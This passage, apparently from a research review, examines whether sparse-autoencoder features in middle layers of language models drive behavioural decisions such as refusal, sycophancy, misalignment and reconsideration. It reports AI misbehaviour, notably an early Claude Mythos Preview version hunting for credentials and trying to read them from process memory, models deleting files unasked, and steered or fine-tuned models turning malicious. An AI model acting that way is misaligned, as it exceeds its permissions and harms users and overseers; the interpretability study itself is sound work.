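Most of the typical effects are tiny. If nothing else changes, a drop of 0.002 lowers a word's odds by 0.2%, while Llama's drop of 0.374 lowers them by about 31%. The averages are higher because a minority of features have much larger effects. Across models, the mean drop was 0.52 for numbers, 0.22 for function words such as "the", and 0.06 for ordinary nouns.

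In the Gemma models, the damage generally increased with depth. For GemmaScope features in Gemma-2-2B, the mean drop was 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last. In Gemma-2-9B, it was 0.006 at layer 8 and 0.616 at layer 39, then fell to 0.219 in the final layer. Early features disrupted later layers 4 to 16 times as much as late features did. Some of this difference arises because the measure sums the disruption across all later layers, and an early layer has more of them.

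The pattern in Llama is nearly the opposite. The mean drop was largest at layer 1 (1.83), stayed between roughly 0.6 and 1.0 through most of the middle layers, and was only 0.11 at layer 30. These results don't fit well with the paper's general claim that removing late features changes the output directly, while removing early ones mainly disrupts later layers.

How Cho and colleagues chose features may explain much of the difference. They looked for directions close to a word's input embedding. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so this search also finds features that resemble the unembedding. In Llama, where the matrices differ, it would miss many late features that promote words. The search found 328 features at layer 1 of Llama but 13 at layer 30 and one at layer 31, although the weight-based study classed more than half of Llama's last-layer features as semantic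 on the output side. The Llama result is therefore weak evidence about late features that promote words.

Part of the drop in score also comes from the features' resemblance to the word's embedding. At Llama's layer 1, Cho and colleagues compared the chosen features with others that were as close as possible to the same word's embedding. Removing the chosen features lowered the score by 1.91 on average, and removing the others lowered it by 1.32, even though most of the others were much less similar to the embedding. At layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, the drops were 0.475 and 0.035.

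### How much depends on the SAE

In the recovery column, a feature counts as recovered if the word's average rank in the logit lens at the same layer after the removal is no worse than twice its earlier rank. Cho and colleagues conclude that LlamaScope features are locally redundant, meaning other features can take over, while most GemmaScope and BatchTopK features are harder to replace.

This is hard to separate from the choice of model, because LlamaScope was tested only on Llama-based models and the other families only on Gemma. The logit lens is also likely to work badly in Llama's early layers. A word that ranks 20,000th before the removal and 30,000th after it counts as recovered, even though the readout was never informative. Llama's large drops in final score are another reason to doubt that its features are simply redundant.

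Comparisons within one model give better evidence that results depend on the SAE. For the "al" in "et al." at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, removing the GemmaScope feature lowered the score by 0.38, which cuts the odds by about a third. Removing the BatchTopK feature lowered it by 2.72, which cuts the odds by more than nine-tenths. Across 627 pairs of features matched by word, BatchTopK features had moderately stronger effects on later layers and slightly stronger effects on the word's final rank, but recovery was about the same.

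Another test, at layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, varied how many features an SAE could use at once. Removing one feature lowered its word's score by an average of 0.152 when 25 features were active and 0.036 when 100 were. The model was the same in both cases, so how important a feature appears depends partly on how finely the SAE divides up the model's activations. A second type of SAE showed no such trend.

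Even a large drop in a word's score doesn't show that the model strictly needs the feature to write that word. Cho and colleagues measured the drop wherever the feature was active, whether or not the model was about to write the word. A feature for "Manhattan" may be active because "Manhattan" has just appeared, when the model is unlikely to write it again. Neither their experiment nor the weight-based ablations measured how often the model switched to a different word. They also didn't test a choice between wordings, such as "I'm sorry" and "I can't" in a reply that declines either way.

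### Counting features before a noun

In *The Grounding Gap*, a study mainly of how language models and people understand abstract concepts, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) also looked at features just before the model writes a particular word. They had Gemini write ten sentences for each of 425 nouns, designed so that the noun was easy to guess as the last word. They then removed the noun, gave the rest to Gemma-3-4B and recorded which features were active at the final position.

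For each noun, the study kept features whose median activity across the noun's ten sentences was above zero. Relatively few features met this criterion up to layers 15 to 17. The number was about 1,500 at layer 17, halfway up the model, rose to about 3,500 at layer 24, and then stayed level. A smaller set of features responded to at least five nouns from one category, such as social or emotional words. Their number increased slightly after layer 15, stayed flat, and jumped in the last layer.

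Chlapanis and colleagues take the first rise as a sign that the model starts making decisions about the next word around layer 17. They hypothesise that the second set mostly handles category-level decisions based on the theme of the sentence. The counts fit that reading, but the features could instead represent the context that makes a noun predictable, and the number active can also vary with how each layer's SAE was trained. The counts alone don't show that any of these features resembles its noun's unembedding, promotes the noun or is needed to produce it.

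The timing also fits the two-part view only loosely. If the first rise marks the choice of a word, that choice begins at the midpoint, and the count stops growing at about 70% of depth, well before the last layers. If the second set represents broader decisions, its largest increase should not come in the final layer.

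## Do middle-layer features cause behaviour?

Researchers can tell whether a feature promotes a word from a single score, but to test whether it changes a model's behaviour, they have to alter the feature, let the model write whole replies and grade them. They can't do this for millions of features, so they first have to choose candidates. Wang and colleagues began with the features whose activity changed most when a model's behaviour changed.

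### Features that change with training

One study of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad advice in a narrow area makes it malicious more broadly, trained copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 questions each, paired with bad answers. It then gave them 44 prompts, one of which asked what the model would do as ruler of the world. Another model graded the replies and counted a reply as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical.

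Wang and colleagues measured each feature's average activity on these prompts before and after the training. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features in their middle-layer SAE whose activity had risen most. For the best 40, they adjusted the strength so that at most 10% of the replies were incoherent, and they kept the ten features with the strongest effects.

The strongest of the ten features activates on quotations from morally questionable characters and is therefore called the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the trained copies. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm. The table gives scores in per cent for GPT-4o, for GPT-4o steered with three of the features, and for a copy trained on obviously wrong health advice.

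| Behaviour | GPT-4o | Toxic persona | Sarcastic advice | Sarcasm and satire | Trained on bad health advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall misalignment | 0 | 57 | 43 | 38 | 60 |
| Illegal recommendations | 0 | 54 | 76 | 43 | 96 |
| Invented facts | 0 | 16 | 38 | 81 | 100 |
| Factual errors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 84 |
| Satirical or absurd answers | 1 | 1 | 18 | 39 | 4 |

Steering with the toxic persona feature and training on bad health advice produced almost the same overall score but different behaviour. The steered model made no factual errors, while the trained copy made them most of the time. No single feature reproduced the full pattern of any trained copy. Each of these features can change what GPT-4o does, but the training probably didn't work by switching on one decision to be malicious.

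A feature can also become more active without any visible change in behaviour. When only 5% of the training answers were bad, the toxic persona feature's activation had already risen substantially, while the misalignment scores were still about zero. Wang and colleagues see this as a possible early warning, but it also means that higher activation in the middle layer doesn't by itself show that the model will misbehave.

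### How attribution works

A feature can change along with a behaviour without causing it, so choosing features by how much they change can select ones that have no effect on the behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give a minimal example in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* Two units always have the same value across ordinary prompts, but the output depends only on the second. The first unit therefore predicts the output perfectly, even though changing it has no effect.

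Dupre la Tour and Mossing had worked on the persona study and wanted a method that looks for causes directly. It also had to work on a single model, since there isn't always a well-behaved version to compare with. Their method starts with one prompt and one completion C that shows the behaviour. The loss is

L = −log p(C)

so a less likely completion has a higher loss. The logarithm is natural, and the unit is called a nat. Let a be the middle-layer activation at one token of the prompt, ā the average activation over many other prompts, and d the feature's direction, with length 1. To keep things simple, the method ignores the SAE's encoder and takes a · d as the amount of the feature present.

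Mean ablation replaces that amount with its average and leaves the rest of the activation alone:

a′ = a − [(a − ā) · d] d

The effect on the loss is

ΔL = L(a′) − L(a)

If ΔL is positive, the completion becomes less likely without the feature, so the feature was supporting it. A first-order Taylor approximation avoids a separate run for every feature by treating the loss as a straight line near a. With g for the gradient of the loss with respect to a, the change in loss is roughly the gradient times the change in activation:

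ΔL ≈ g · (a′ − a) = −(g · d) × [(a − ā) · d]

This is the feature's attribution at that token. One forward and one backward pass give the gradient g at every token of the prompt, and the remaining arithmetic takes little compute, even for two million features. The approximation is good only if the gradient stays fairly constant between a and a′.

A feature's attribution is large only when the feature strongly influences the completion and is unusually active on the prompt. The gradient alone would also pick out features that were inactive on the prompt but could produce the completion if activated.

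Dupre la Tour and Mossing average the attribution over all the tokens of the prompt. To focus the score on the behaviour, they subtract the same average for a second completion without the behaviour, given to the same prompt. They then average these differences over many pairs of completions.

In an invented example with one prompt token, a feature is 2.5 units above its average, and g · d is −0.8 for a malicious reply and −0.1 for a harmless one.

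| Completion | g · d | (a − ā) · d | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | −0.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 nats |
| Harmless | −0.1 | 2.5 | 0.25 nats |
| Difference | | | 1.75 nats |

By this estimate, removing the feature would make the malicious reply about 7.4 times less likely and the harmless one about 1.3 times less likely. The odds of the malicious reply against the harmless one would fall by a factor of about 5.8. A feature for the question's subject might support both replies equally, which would make its difference zero.

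The 2.5 is the same in both rows because both replies follow the same prompt. In the real experiments the model produced both replies, so its activations on the prompt were also identical. The replies must have diverged afterwards, when the model sampled its first tokens. A feature with a high score therefore makes a kind of reply more likely, but doesn't settle what the model will do on a given occasion. That is enough for a behavioural decision in the sense used here. The method also misses any feature that becomes active only while the model is writing.

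The attribution score also does not separate a feature's effect on the model's decision from its effect on wording. The loss covers every word of the completion, so a feature that merely promotes the word "outrage" will score well if malicious replies contain that word more often than harmless ones do. Averaging over pairs removes quirks of individual replies, but not vocabulary that the malicious replies share. The steering experiments, in which replies are graded, therefore matter more than the attribution scores.

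### Two case studies

In the first case, a model had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. Dupre la Tour and Mossing collected 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned completions from it and selected the 100 features with the largest attribution differences. In the second case, a model sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. They used 148 pairs and again selected the top 100 features.

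They then steered with each feature by subtracting it from the model with the problem, to see whether the behaviour became rarer, and by adding it to a separate model without the problem, to see whether the behaviour appeared. GPT-5 graded the new replies. For comparison, they repeated this with the 100 features whose activity differed most between the two models, the criterion the persona study used.

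In both cases, more of the features chosen by attribution than of those chosen by activation differences could steer the model towards or away from the behaviour, and their average effect was larger. Attribution uses replies the model has already written, while the grades come from new ones, so the test isn't circular. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect activation differences to do even worse after broader training, because many more features would change for unrelated reasons.

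The same feature ranked first by attribution for both misalignment and undesirable validation, and it also had the strongest steering effect. Adding it raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The 53% must mean percentage points, since the aligned model showed no misaligned behaviour to begin with. The texts that activate the feature most are long political arguments and emotional public commentary, and replies steered with it are aggressive and incendiary. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature.

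This is strong evidence that a middle-layer feature can change behaviour, but the feature doesn't look much like a decision to flatter a user's mistaken belief or to give malicious advice, which are different choices. An over-the-top tone could plausibly make both more likely, just as an angry speaker is more likely both to cheer on an ally and to threaten an opponent. If so, the feature represents something that influences several decisions, which form elsewhere or later.

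### How well attribution predicts interventions

Guo and colleagues tested the general method, which uses gradients to estimate a feature's effect, on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, with tasks such as naming a country's capital or adding two numbers. They compared it with linear probes, which predict the effect of changing a feature from how the feature and the answer vary together across prompts. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient estimate got the direction right in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the probes. The probes scored below 50% partly because a prediction of no effect counted as wrong, and they often predicted no effect for features active only at positions outside the probes' input.

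In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A method based on association ranked one feature first, but removing that feature barely changed the probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The gradient estimate was close to both results.

The estimates were less accurate for large changes. When Guo and colleagues steered by as much as a feature's highest observed activity, attribution still gave the right direction for nearly all features. At five times that strength, the estimates were off by more than half for most features. Steering strong enough to change the character of a reply may well be outside the reliable range, so attribution is better for shortlisting features than for predicting the effects of steering. The study also used one layer per model and scored short, known answers, which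 is closer to choosing a token than to deciding how to behave.

*MoRFI* (2026) ranks features by how steadily they change across a series of trained models. The features it selected overlapped by only 18% to 41% with those selected by the size of the change between the first and last models. Most of the features that only the simpler method ranked highly did not improve accuracy when the researchers steered with them. The best steering strengths also pushed features well past their levels in the original model. A steered model can therefore behave as researchers want without returning to the state that normally produces that behaviour.

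### The "assistant persona" feature

Wang and colleagues looked at features that became more active after training on bad advice. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, looked at the 1,000 that became less active. The feature whose activity fell most responds to instructional and explanatory writing with a tone that reminded the researchers of ChatGPT. In conversations, it is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where it is more active than any other feature in the SAE.

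Restoring this feature in each misaligned model brought misalignment below 1%, and less than 1% of replies were incoherent. The other features that reduced misalignment all made the replies less coherent. The steering was fairly strong, at 0.4 times the typical length of the whole activation vector, and was applied to every token.

Subtracting the best of these restoring features from the original model often caused little misalignment. Subtracting the assistant persona feature made its answers "creative, abstract, and whimsical", according to GPT-5. The toxic persona feature and others like it could both misalign the original model and realign a misaligned one. OpenAI concludes that some features drive misalignment and others protect against it.

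Raising the feature produced helpful behaviour more reliably than lowering it produced malicious behaviour. This asymmetry is a reason not to treat one feature as the model's decision, since a feature that determined the choice alone should have worked equally reliably in both directions. The results fit better with a persona that becomes active at the start of the reply. Later tokens can access it through attention, and it influences many choices without specifying any of them.

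### Recognising a name

A different kind of decision is whether to admit ignorance. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for SAE features that were active on one group and not on the other:

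separation score = share of unknown names on which the feature is active − share of known names on which it is active

A feature active on 80% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.75. For features that detect known names, the score is the rate on known names minus the rate on unknown ones.

Unlike the OpenAI studies, this search covered every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the best scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. The features that worked best across all four kinds of name were a little higher in the model. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026), which re-examines these features, places the known-name feature at layer 13 and the unknown-name feature at layer 15.

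Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version of the model with the unknown-name and known-name features, using 100 questions each about unknown players, films, cities and songs. With the unknown-name feature, the model declined to answer almost every question of all four kinds. It also declined to say where LeBron James was born. The known-name feature made the model decline less often, but its effect was smaller. In one case it made the model invent a birth date for a basketball player who doesn't exist and describe him as a baseball player.

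One set of replies shows the difference between deciding and wording particularly well. The question was where Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to the model, was born. Without steering, the model said Berlin. As the researchers added more of the unknown-name feature, its replies changed as follows:

| Steering strength | Reply, in summary |
|---|---|
| 0 | Born in Berlin |
| 200 | Has no access to real-time information |
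| 400 | Couldn't find any information about such a player |
| 500 | Thinks the user means a professional soccer player of that name |
| 600 | Is unable to give details of his birthplace |

In three of these replies, the model declines in different words, as one would expect if the feature affects the decision more than the wording. But the effect isn't steady, since the model starts to identify the player at 500 and declines again at 600.

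The steering strengths in the main experiment were about twice the length of the residual stream, so steering alone doesn't show that the model normally works this way. Ferrando and colleagues therefore also changed the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-name direction, and the model declined to answer far less often. This is better evidence that the model relies on the direction, but it shows little about which layers matter because the change affected every layer at once.

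The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known-name feature didn't reduce declining at all.

The SAEs were trained on the base model, before chat training taught it to decline questions about unfamiliar names. The feature is therefore more likely to represent "unfamiliar name" than "decline to answer". Chat training seems to have connected this existing signal to a new behaviour. The signal is an input to the decision, which could form anywhere between layer 15 and the output.

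Ferrando and colleagues found that attention heads at layers 18 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B copy facts from a name to the end of the prompt, and that these heads attend less to unknown names than to known ones. Adding the unknown-name feature reduced this attention even for well-known names. The feature therefore changes what later layers retrieve, and whether the model answers or declines depends partly on those layers. The evidence is more mixed in Gemma 2 9B, where the best unknown-name feature reduced attention significantly more than a random feature in only one of ten comparisons, although the second-best did so in nine.

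### When more of a feature produces less of the behaviour

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a feature for "unsafe and risky code" that, unlike the features in the studies so far, did not push behaviour in the direction its label suggests. An early version of the model had to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but it lacked the credentials to sign. After the user insisted that it had managed before, the model searched the computer for credentials, then tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. The feature was active at intervals during this and peaked when the model proposed the tools for reading the memory.

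If the feature drives the risky behaviour, strengthening it should make the model search for credentials more often. Anthropic's researchers tested this by steering with the feature on the same transcript and sampling new continuations.

- **Subtracting the feature** made the search rarer. The model didn't consider looking in memory and carried on with the task by ordinary means.
- **Adding a moderate or large amount** also made the search rarer, but for a different reason. The model stopped, said that the task was unsafe and refused to continue.

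In some other settings, moderate steering increased the bad behaviour and stronger steering led to refusal. Both effects appeared well before the steering was strong enough to make the replies incoherent.

Anthropic's explanation is that the feature both represents the risky action, which makes the model more likely to think of it, and carries a negative connotation, which triggers refusal at high levels. To support this, the researchers compared the feature with directions for various emotions. The ten most similar were all negative and intense, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top. But the similarity was slight, at 0.13 on a scale where 1 means identical, so the main evidence for the explanation is the steering results, and the detailed curve comes from a single transcript.

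The feature clearly affects the decision, but it seems to represent something like "this is risky code" rather than a choice to go ahead. The rest of the model can respond to it by acting or by refusing. An auditor who saw the feature rise in the middle layers would know what kind of code the model was handling, but not which response would follow. Turning the feature down to suppress a bad action might also remove the signal that would have led the model to refuse.

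Another experiment in the same document suggests that some of these effects work through the model's written reasoning. The researchers cut off transcripts just before the model did something destructive, such as deleting files without being asked, and let it continue under steering. They tried SAE features as well as directions built from examples of emotions and character traits, and they report reliable effects for three groups of emotion and trait directions. Directions for calm, positive emotions made the model write less reasoning before acting and made destructive actions more common. Directions for frustration, paranoia or a cautious character had the opposite effects. Anthropic thinks written reasoning protects against destructive actions by making the risks more salient. If that is right, part of the decision forms as the model writes and then reads its own text, rather than being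 present in the middle layers when the steering acts on them.

### Middle-layer features that point to words

Many of the middle-layer features that OpenAI used for steering resemble particular words, which would be unexpected if middle layers dealt only with decisions. For five of these features, the table lists some of the closest tokens under the logit lens.

| Feature | Some of the closest tokens | Effect of adding it |
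|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | "killing", "attackers", "executions" | More misalignment |
| Provocative | "outrage", "screaming", "unacceptable" | More misalignment and undesirable validation |
| Sarcastic advice | "align", "preferably", "mission" | More misalignment |
| Assistant persona | "Generally", "Suggestions", "Depends" | Less misalignment |
| Sad news | "tragic", "sadly", "unfortunately" | Less misalignment |

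Only the sarcastic advice feature has a list with no clear connection to its label. The sad news feature is the hardest to reconcile with the two-part view. It responds to grief and remorse, which have no obvious link to safe behaviour, but refusals often begin with "unfortunately". Steering may change the behaviour simply by making the model more likely to write such a word, which a warning or refusal would naturally follow. "Generally" and "Depends" could similarly lead into measured advice. OpenAI did not test whether steering works this way.

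The toxic persona feature is harder to explain that way. The tokens that the logit lens lists for it share a theme, but a model asked for quick ways to make money can recommend a crime without using any of them. The graders looked for malicious intent in whole replies, and steering with the feature made the model write like a comically evil character. Wang and colleagues also found that the tokens that activate such features often have no obvious relation to the concept. The features seem to track the character of a long passage, so the lists probably show the vocabulary that goes with a persona rather than which token comes next. The logit lens is also less reliable in middle layers than in late ones.

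None of the OpenAI experiments compares layers, so they don't show whether the midpoint of GPT-4o is a better place to steer than any other. Later work has tended to use the middle too. For example, *BLOCK-EM* (2026), which adapts the persona study's method to prevent emergent misalignment, uses a middle layer and cites that study as one of its reasons. Ferrando and colleagues compare layers by how well their features separate known names from unknown ones, but they didn't steer at each layer to see where the model's tendency to decline to answer was easiest to change.

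## Does the decision come before the choice of words?

Researchers can test this by following one behaviour through several layers of the same model. Each layer number below is given with its relative depth so that results can be compared across models. Most of the studies count layers from zero, so the last layer's relative depth is slightly below 100%.

### Three steps to a refusal

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in many chat models depends on one direction in the residual stream. Adding it makes a model refuse requests that it would normally answer. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (2025), a short research post, suggests a mechanism with three steps:

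1. Starting in the early-middle layers, the model works out from the prompt whether to refuse.
2. The result takes the form of activity along the refusal direction.
3. The model turns that activity into the text of a refusal.

Arditi and colleagues focused on the second step. The post examines the first step in the 26-layer chat version of Gemma 2 2B and leaves the third open.

The researchers measured the refusal signal at layer 15 (58%), at the last token of the prompt:

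R = h · r

Here h is the residual stream at that point and r is the refusal direction. They then computed how R responds to small changes at layer 5 (19%), and scored each SAE feature there by how much its direction dᵢ would raise R:

score = sum over prompt tokens t of dᵢ · ∂R/∂x(t)

where x(t) is the stream at layer 5 and token t. Unlike Dupre la Tour and Mossing's attribution, this score uses the gradient alone, so it can also pick out features that are inactive on the prompt.

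The researchers wrote three borderline requests that the model normally answers: a strategy for hugging a person, help with a laboratory experiment on a new bacterium, and a way to get a client to pay for a service. The top features included sexual content for the first request, infectious disease for the second, and scams for the third. Adding such a feature at layer 5, on the prompt's tokens only, made the model refuse. Randomly chosen features had a smaller effect on R.

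This supports the first step, since the model's reading of a request a fifth of the way through its layers affects the refusal signal past the midpoint. It doesn't show when the decision forms, because the signal could have settled at any layer between 5 and 15. The method would also place the reading before the refusal signal in any case, since a gradient can only trace an effect from a later layer back to an earlier one. The researchers acknowledge that they picked the prompts carefully and that the method works less well on requests far from the border between answering and refusing.

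The content of the refusals complicates the three steps. With the infectious disease feature, the model refused on the grounds that it might help create a dangerous pathogen. Adding the refusal direction produced refusals with different content. Some of the material for the wording was therefore in the residual stream 19% of the way through the layers, earlier than the layer where the researchers measured the decision. It seems to have reached the reply without passing through the refusal direction.

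### One refusal rate, several styles

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal. These included refusals of harmful requests, such as help with a crime, and of requests with missing information, tasks the model cannot do, and questions that treat it as a person. Each direction is the difference between the model's average state on at least 32 prompts that it should decline and its average state on an equal number of harmless ones. They took these states from a token just before the reply, at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B (48% of the way through the model) and layers 15 to 16 of Llama 3.1 8B (47% to 50%).

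The directions differed considerably. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles, the median pair scored 0.57. The directions for hate speech and help with crimes scored 0.92 against each other, while those for requests with missing information and harmless requests that sound dangerous scored −0.06.

Joad and colleagues steered each model with each direction on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, half of which the unsteered model refused. Under strong steering, Gemma refused at least 98% of the harmful prompts and 88% to 100% of the harmless ones with every direction. Llama refused at least 92% of the harmful prompts with nine of the eleven directions, but only 65% with the direction for missing information. The refusals themselves differed between directions much more than the refusal rates did.

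| Source of the direction | How the steered model declined |
|---|---|
| Questions that treat the model as a person | Stressed that it is not human |
| Requests with missing information | Briefly expressed confusion |
| Unanswerable questions and tasks it cannot do | Said that the task was impossible or beyond its control |
| Hate speech, crimes, inappropriate topics and unqualified advice | Gave moral judgements or professional disclaimers |
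| General safety prompts and harmless requests that sound dangerous | Mentioned safety, illegality or harm |

The similar refusal rates are partly a ceiling effect. Once steering is strong enough for a model to refuse almost everything, no direction can produce many more refusals than another. Most of the directions from outside the safety categories also took effect more gradually as the strength increased. The evidence on style consists of example replies and doesn't measure how consistently each direction produced its style.

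Joad and colleagues explain the pattern with SAE features. For each kind of refusal, they listed the 1,000 features in Gemma whose activity best separated prompts the model should decline from prompts it should answer. They did this at three layers, using SAEs with 16,384 features each.

| Layer | Relative depth | Features on all eleven lists | Features on at least one list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 21% | 591 | About 1,400 |
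| 20 | 48% | 517 | About 1,440 |
| 31 | 74% | 421 | About 1,580 |

The shared features included some that responded to requests for harmful or illicit content and for disinformation. More specialised features responded to ridicule, requests for visual art or requests to transcribe audio. Joad and colleagues hypothesise that refusal has a small shared core and a long tail of features for particular styles and subjects. The core may look larger than it is, because an SAE has few active features at each token, and the lower entries on a list of 1,000 may barely separate the two groups.

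A simplified version shows how this could produce the steering results. Suppose every refusal direction is the sum of a shared part c and its own part s:

direction for kind k = c + s(k)

Steering with any of them adds some of c, which makes the model refuse, while s(k) changes the manner. If all the parts are equally long and at right angles to one another, any two directions will have a similarity of 0.5, which is not far from the median in the experiment. (The pair at −0.06 doesn't fit so neatly.)

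So a model can represent whether to decline separately from how to decline. But this experiment cannot show which comes first, because both were already in the same activation, at the same layer and token. Steering that activation shows only that later layers respond to both. The core shrinks with depth while the number of features outside it rises from about 810 to about 1,160. This weakly suggests an order, but many specialised features were already present at 21% depth, and much of the core remained at 74%.

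"Style" here also covers more than wording. It includes the grounds for declining, such as "I can't hear audio" or "that would be illegal", and whether the model asks for missing details or condemns the request. The experiment did not isolate the narrower choice between "I'm sorry" and "I can't". According to Joad and colleagues, *Understanding Refusal in Language Models* (2025) found a related division, with separate sets of features for recognising harm and for refusing.

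### Sycophancy in six layers

*Gotta Catch them all* comes closer to showing at which layers each step happens. It studies sycophancy in the 42-layer chat version of Gemma 2 9B and distinguishes three reasons for agreeing with someone: warmth, a wish for approval and fear of conflict. The researchers paired each of 948 social situations, generated by GPT-4o-mini, with four system prompts, one for each reason and one describing a neutral, honest person. They then subtracted the model's state under the neutral prompt from its state under each of the others to isolate what each kind of sycophancy added.

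To measure what these additions did, the researchers removed their main directions at one layer and looked at how far the probabilities of the next token moved:

effect = (K(removed) − K(random)) / (K(zeroed) − K(random))

K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. An effect of 0 means removing the directions did no more than removing random ones, and 1 means it did as much as zeroing the layer's whole output. The last column of the table gives the divergence for the warm kind between the next-token predictions at each layer, read with the logit lens, and those under the neutral prompt. Dashes mark layers missing from the published tables.

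| Layer | Relative depth | Separation of the kinds | Effect of removal (largest of the three kinds) | Divergence from neutral (warm kind) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 33% | 0.138 | 0.001 | – |
| 18 | 43% | 0.365 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| 22 | 52% | 0.266 | 0.063 | 0.011 |
| 26 | 62% | 0.162 | 0.044 | 0.673 |
| 30 | 71% | 0.142 | 0.008 | 11.40 |
| 33 | 79% | – | – | 18.64 |
| 34 | 81% | 0.140 | 0.008 | – |
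| 40 | 95% | – | – | 0.11 |

The paper interprets this as three stages, in which the model represents the kind of sycophancy at about 43% of depth, acts on it from about 52%, and commits to an output at about 76% to 79%. The effect of removal was largest at 52% for the warm kind and at 62% for the conflict-avoiding kind, and it was close to zero at every depth for the approval-seeking kind.

The separation score measures how well the model distinguishes reasons for agreeing with the other person, not whether it has decided to flatter, since all three kinds involve agreeing. The system prompts also stated those reasons, so the model may simply have represented the description it had read. A further test without these prompts reduces that concern, because a classifier still identified the kind from layer 18 with 96.7% accuracy when only the situations differed. However, the situations contained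 cues of their own.

The effect of removal is very small even at its peak, partly because it is measured against the highly destructive step of zeroing a whole layer's output. Layer 18 looks much more important when directions are added instead. When the researchers added the eight main directions for approval-seeking there during neutral runs, they recovered 98% of the change that the full system prompt produced. Results for the other two kinds varied too much for their averages to be very informative. Redundancy, which also complicates the evidence on refusal, could explain why adding these directions has more effect than removing them. Either way, the later peak depends on testing by removal.

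The last column is harder to reconcile with a commitment at 79%. If the model had chosen different words at that point, the predictions should still differ at the output, but they are almost the same again by layer 40. The first word of the reply evidently depends little on whether the model is being sycophantic.

One of the paper's examples shows why. A doctor praises a patient who has doubts about her treatment. In both the conflict-avoiding and the neutral reply, the patient begins by telling the doctor that this is kind, but she goes on to raise her questions only in the neutral one. The decision shows up a few sentences into the reply, while the lens and the removal test both examined the first token.

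### From "but" to "Wait"

Du, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior*, looked in the middle of a reply instead. They studied two models in the style of DeepSeek-R1, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Such models often write "Wait" and reconsider what they have just written. Using 200 maths word problems, Du and colleagues applied the logit lens just before each "Wait", at 535 places in one model and 1,553 in the other.

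The first of three bands of layers was identified in another way, by comparing prompts that asked for detailed reasoning with prompts that asked for concise reasoning. The lens translated the difference between the model's states on the two kinds of prompt into words such as "detailed" and "extensive" in one direction and "concise" and "shorter" in the other.

| Content of the readout | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (28 layers) | Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 (36 layers) |
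|---|---|---|
| How much to think: "detailed" or "concise" | 8–15 (29–54%) | 11–22 (31–61%) |
| Turning or concluding: "but" or "so" | 16–21 (57–75%) | 23–27 (64–75%) |
| Words that begin a reconsideration: "Wait" | 22–27 (79–96%) | 28–35 (78–97%) |

The two models agree closely when their layers are put on a common scale. The order also resembles that in the forged doctor's note example. "But", "However" and "Wait" can begin a change of course, while "So" and "Therefore" lead towards a conclusion. In the middle band, the model seems to compare changing course with concluding, and in the last band it selects a word.

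The word lists make the boundary less clear than the table suggests. For the DeepSeek model, "Wait", "But" and "Let" are on the lists of both turning words and reconsidering words. Du and colleagues found that this overlap accounts for much of the turning words' continued strength in the last layers. "Alternatively" is on their list of words that don't begin a reconsideration, though a model could easily use it to start one.

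They also took readings only where the model went on to write "Wait". The logit lens gives the model's actual prediction at the final layer, so "Wait" had to reach the top by then. Its late rise is therefore weak evidence by itself. The earlier rise of "but" and "so" is more informative because the lens doesn't require it. Comparing these places with similar ones where the model continued without reconsidering would show whether the middle band distinguishes the two outcomes.

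Interventions provide some of the missing evidence. Du and colleagues added "Be detailed" or "Be concise" to the prompt, or steered the first band directly. Pushing towards detailed reasoning made turning words more likely relative to concluding words in the middle band, and words such as "Wait" more likely in the last band. Pushing towards concise reasoning had the opposite effects. The steering results also held for "Hmm" and for medical questions in the DeepSeek model.

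Du and colleagues describe this as a causal chain through all three bands. Their experiments show that changes in the first band affect the other two, but the first band could influence "Wait" without going through the competition between "but" and "so". To test the middle link, they would need to change that competition while leaving the first band alone. The first band also concerns how much to think in general, which is different from deciding to reconsider a particular step.

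### When an answer becomes fixed

Researchers can use activation patching to find the layer where a decision forms, without decoding the layers into words. They swap the residual streams of two prompts with different answers, one layer at a time, and see at which layer the swapped state begins to determine the output.

*We Can Predict Which Layer Will Matter Most* (2026), a March preprint, reports such swaps in GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Swapping had a negligible effect below a threshold at 62% to 71% of depth, but abruptly flipped the answer at or above it. Neither random vectors of the same size nor states from the wrong position reproduced the jump. In the two larger models, the jump stayed in the same place across random seeds and swap strengths. The preprint contrasts this with the gradual changes researchers see when they measure the representations themselves.

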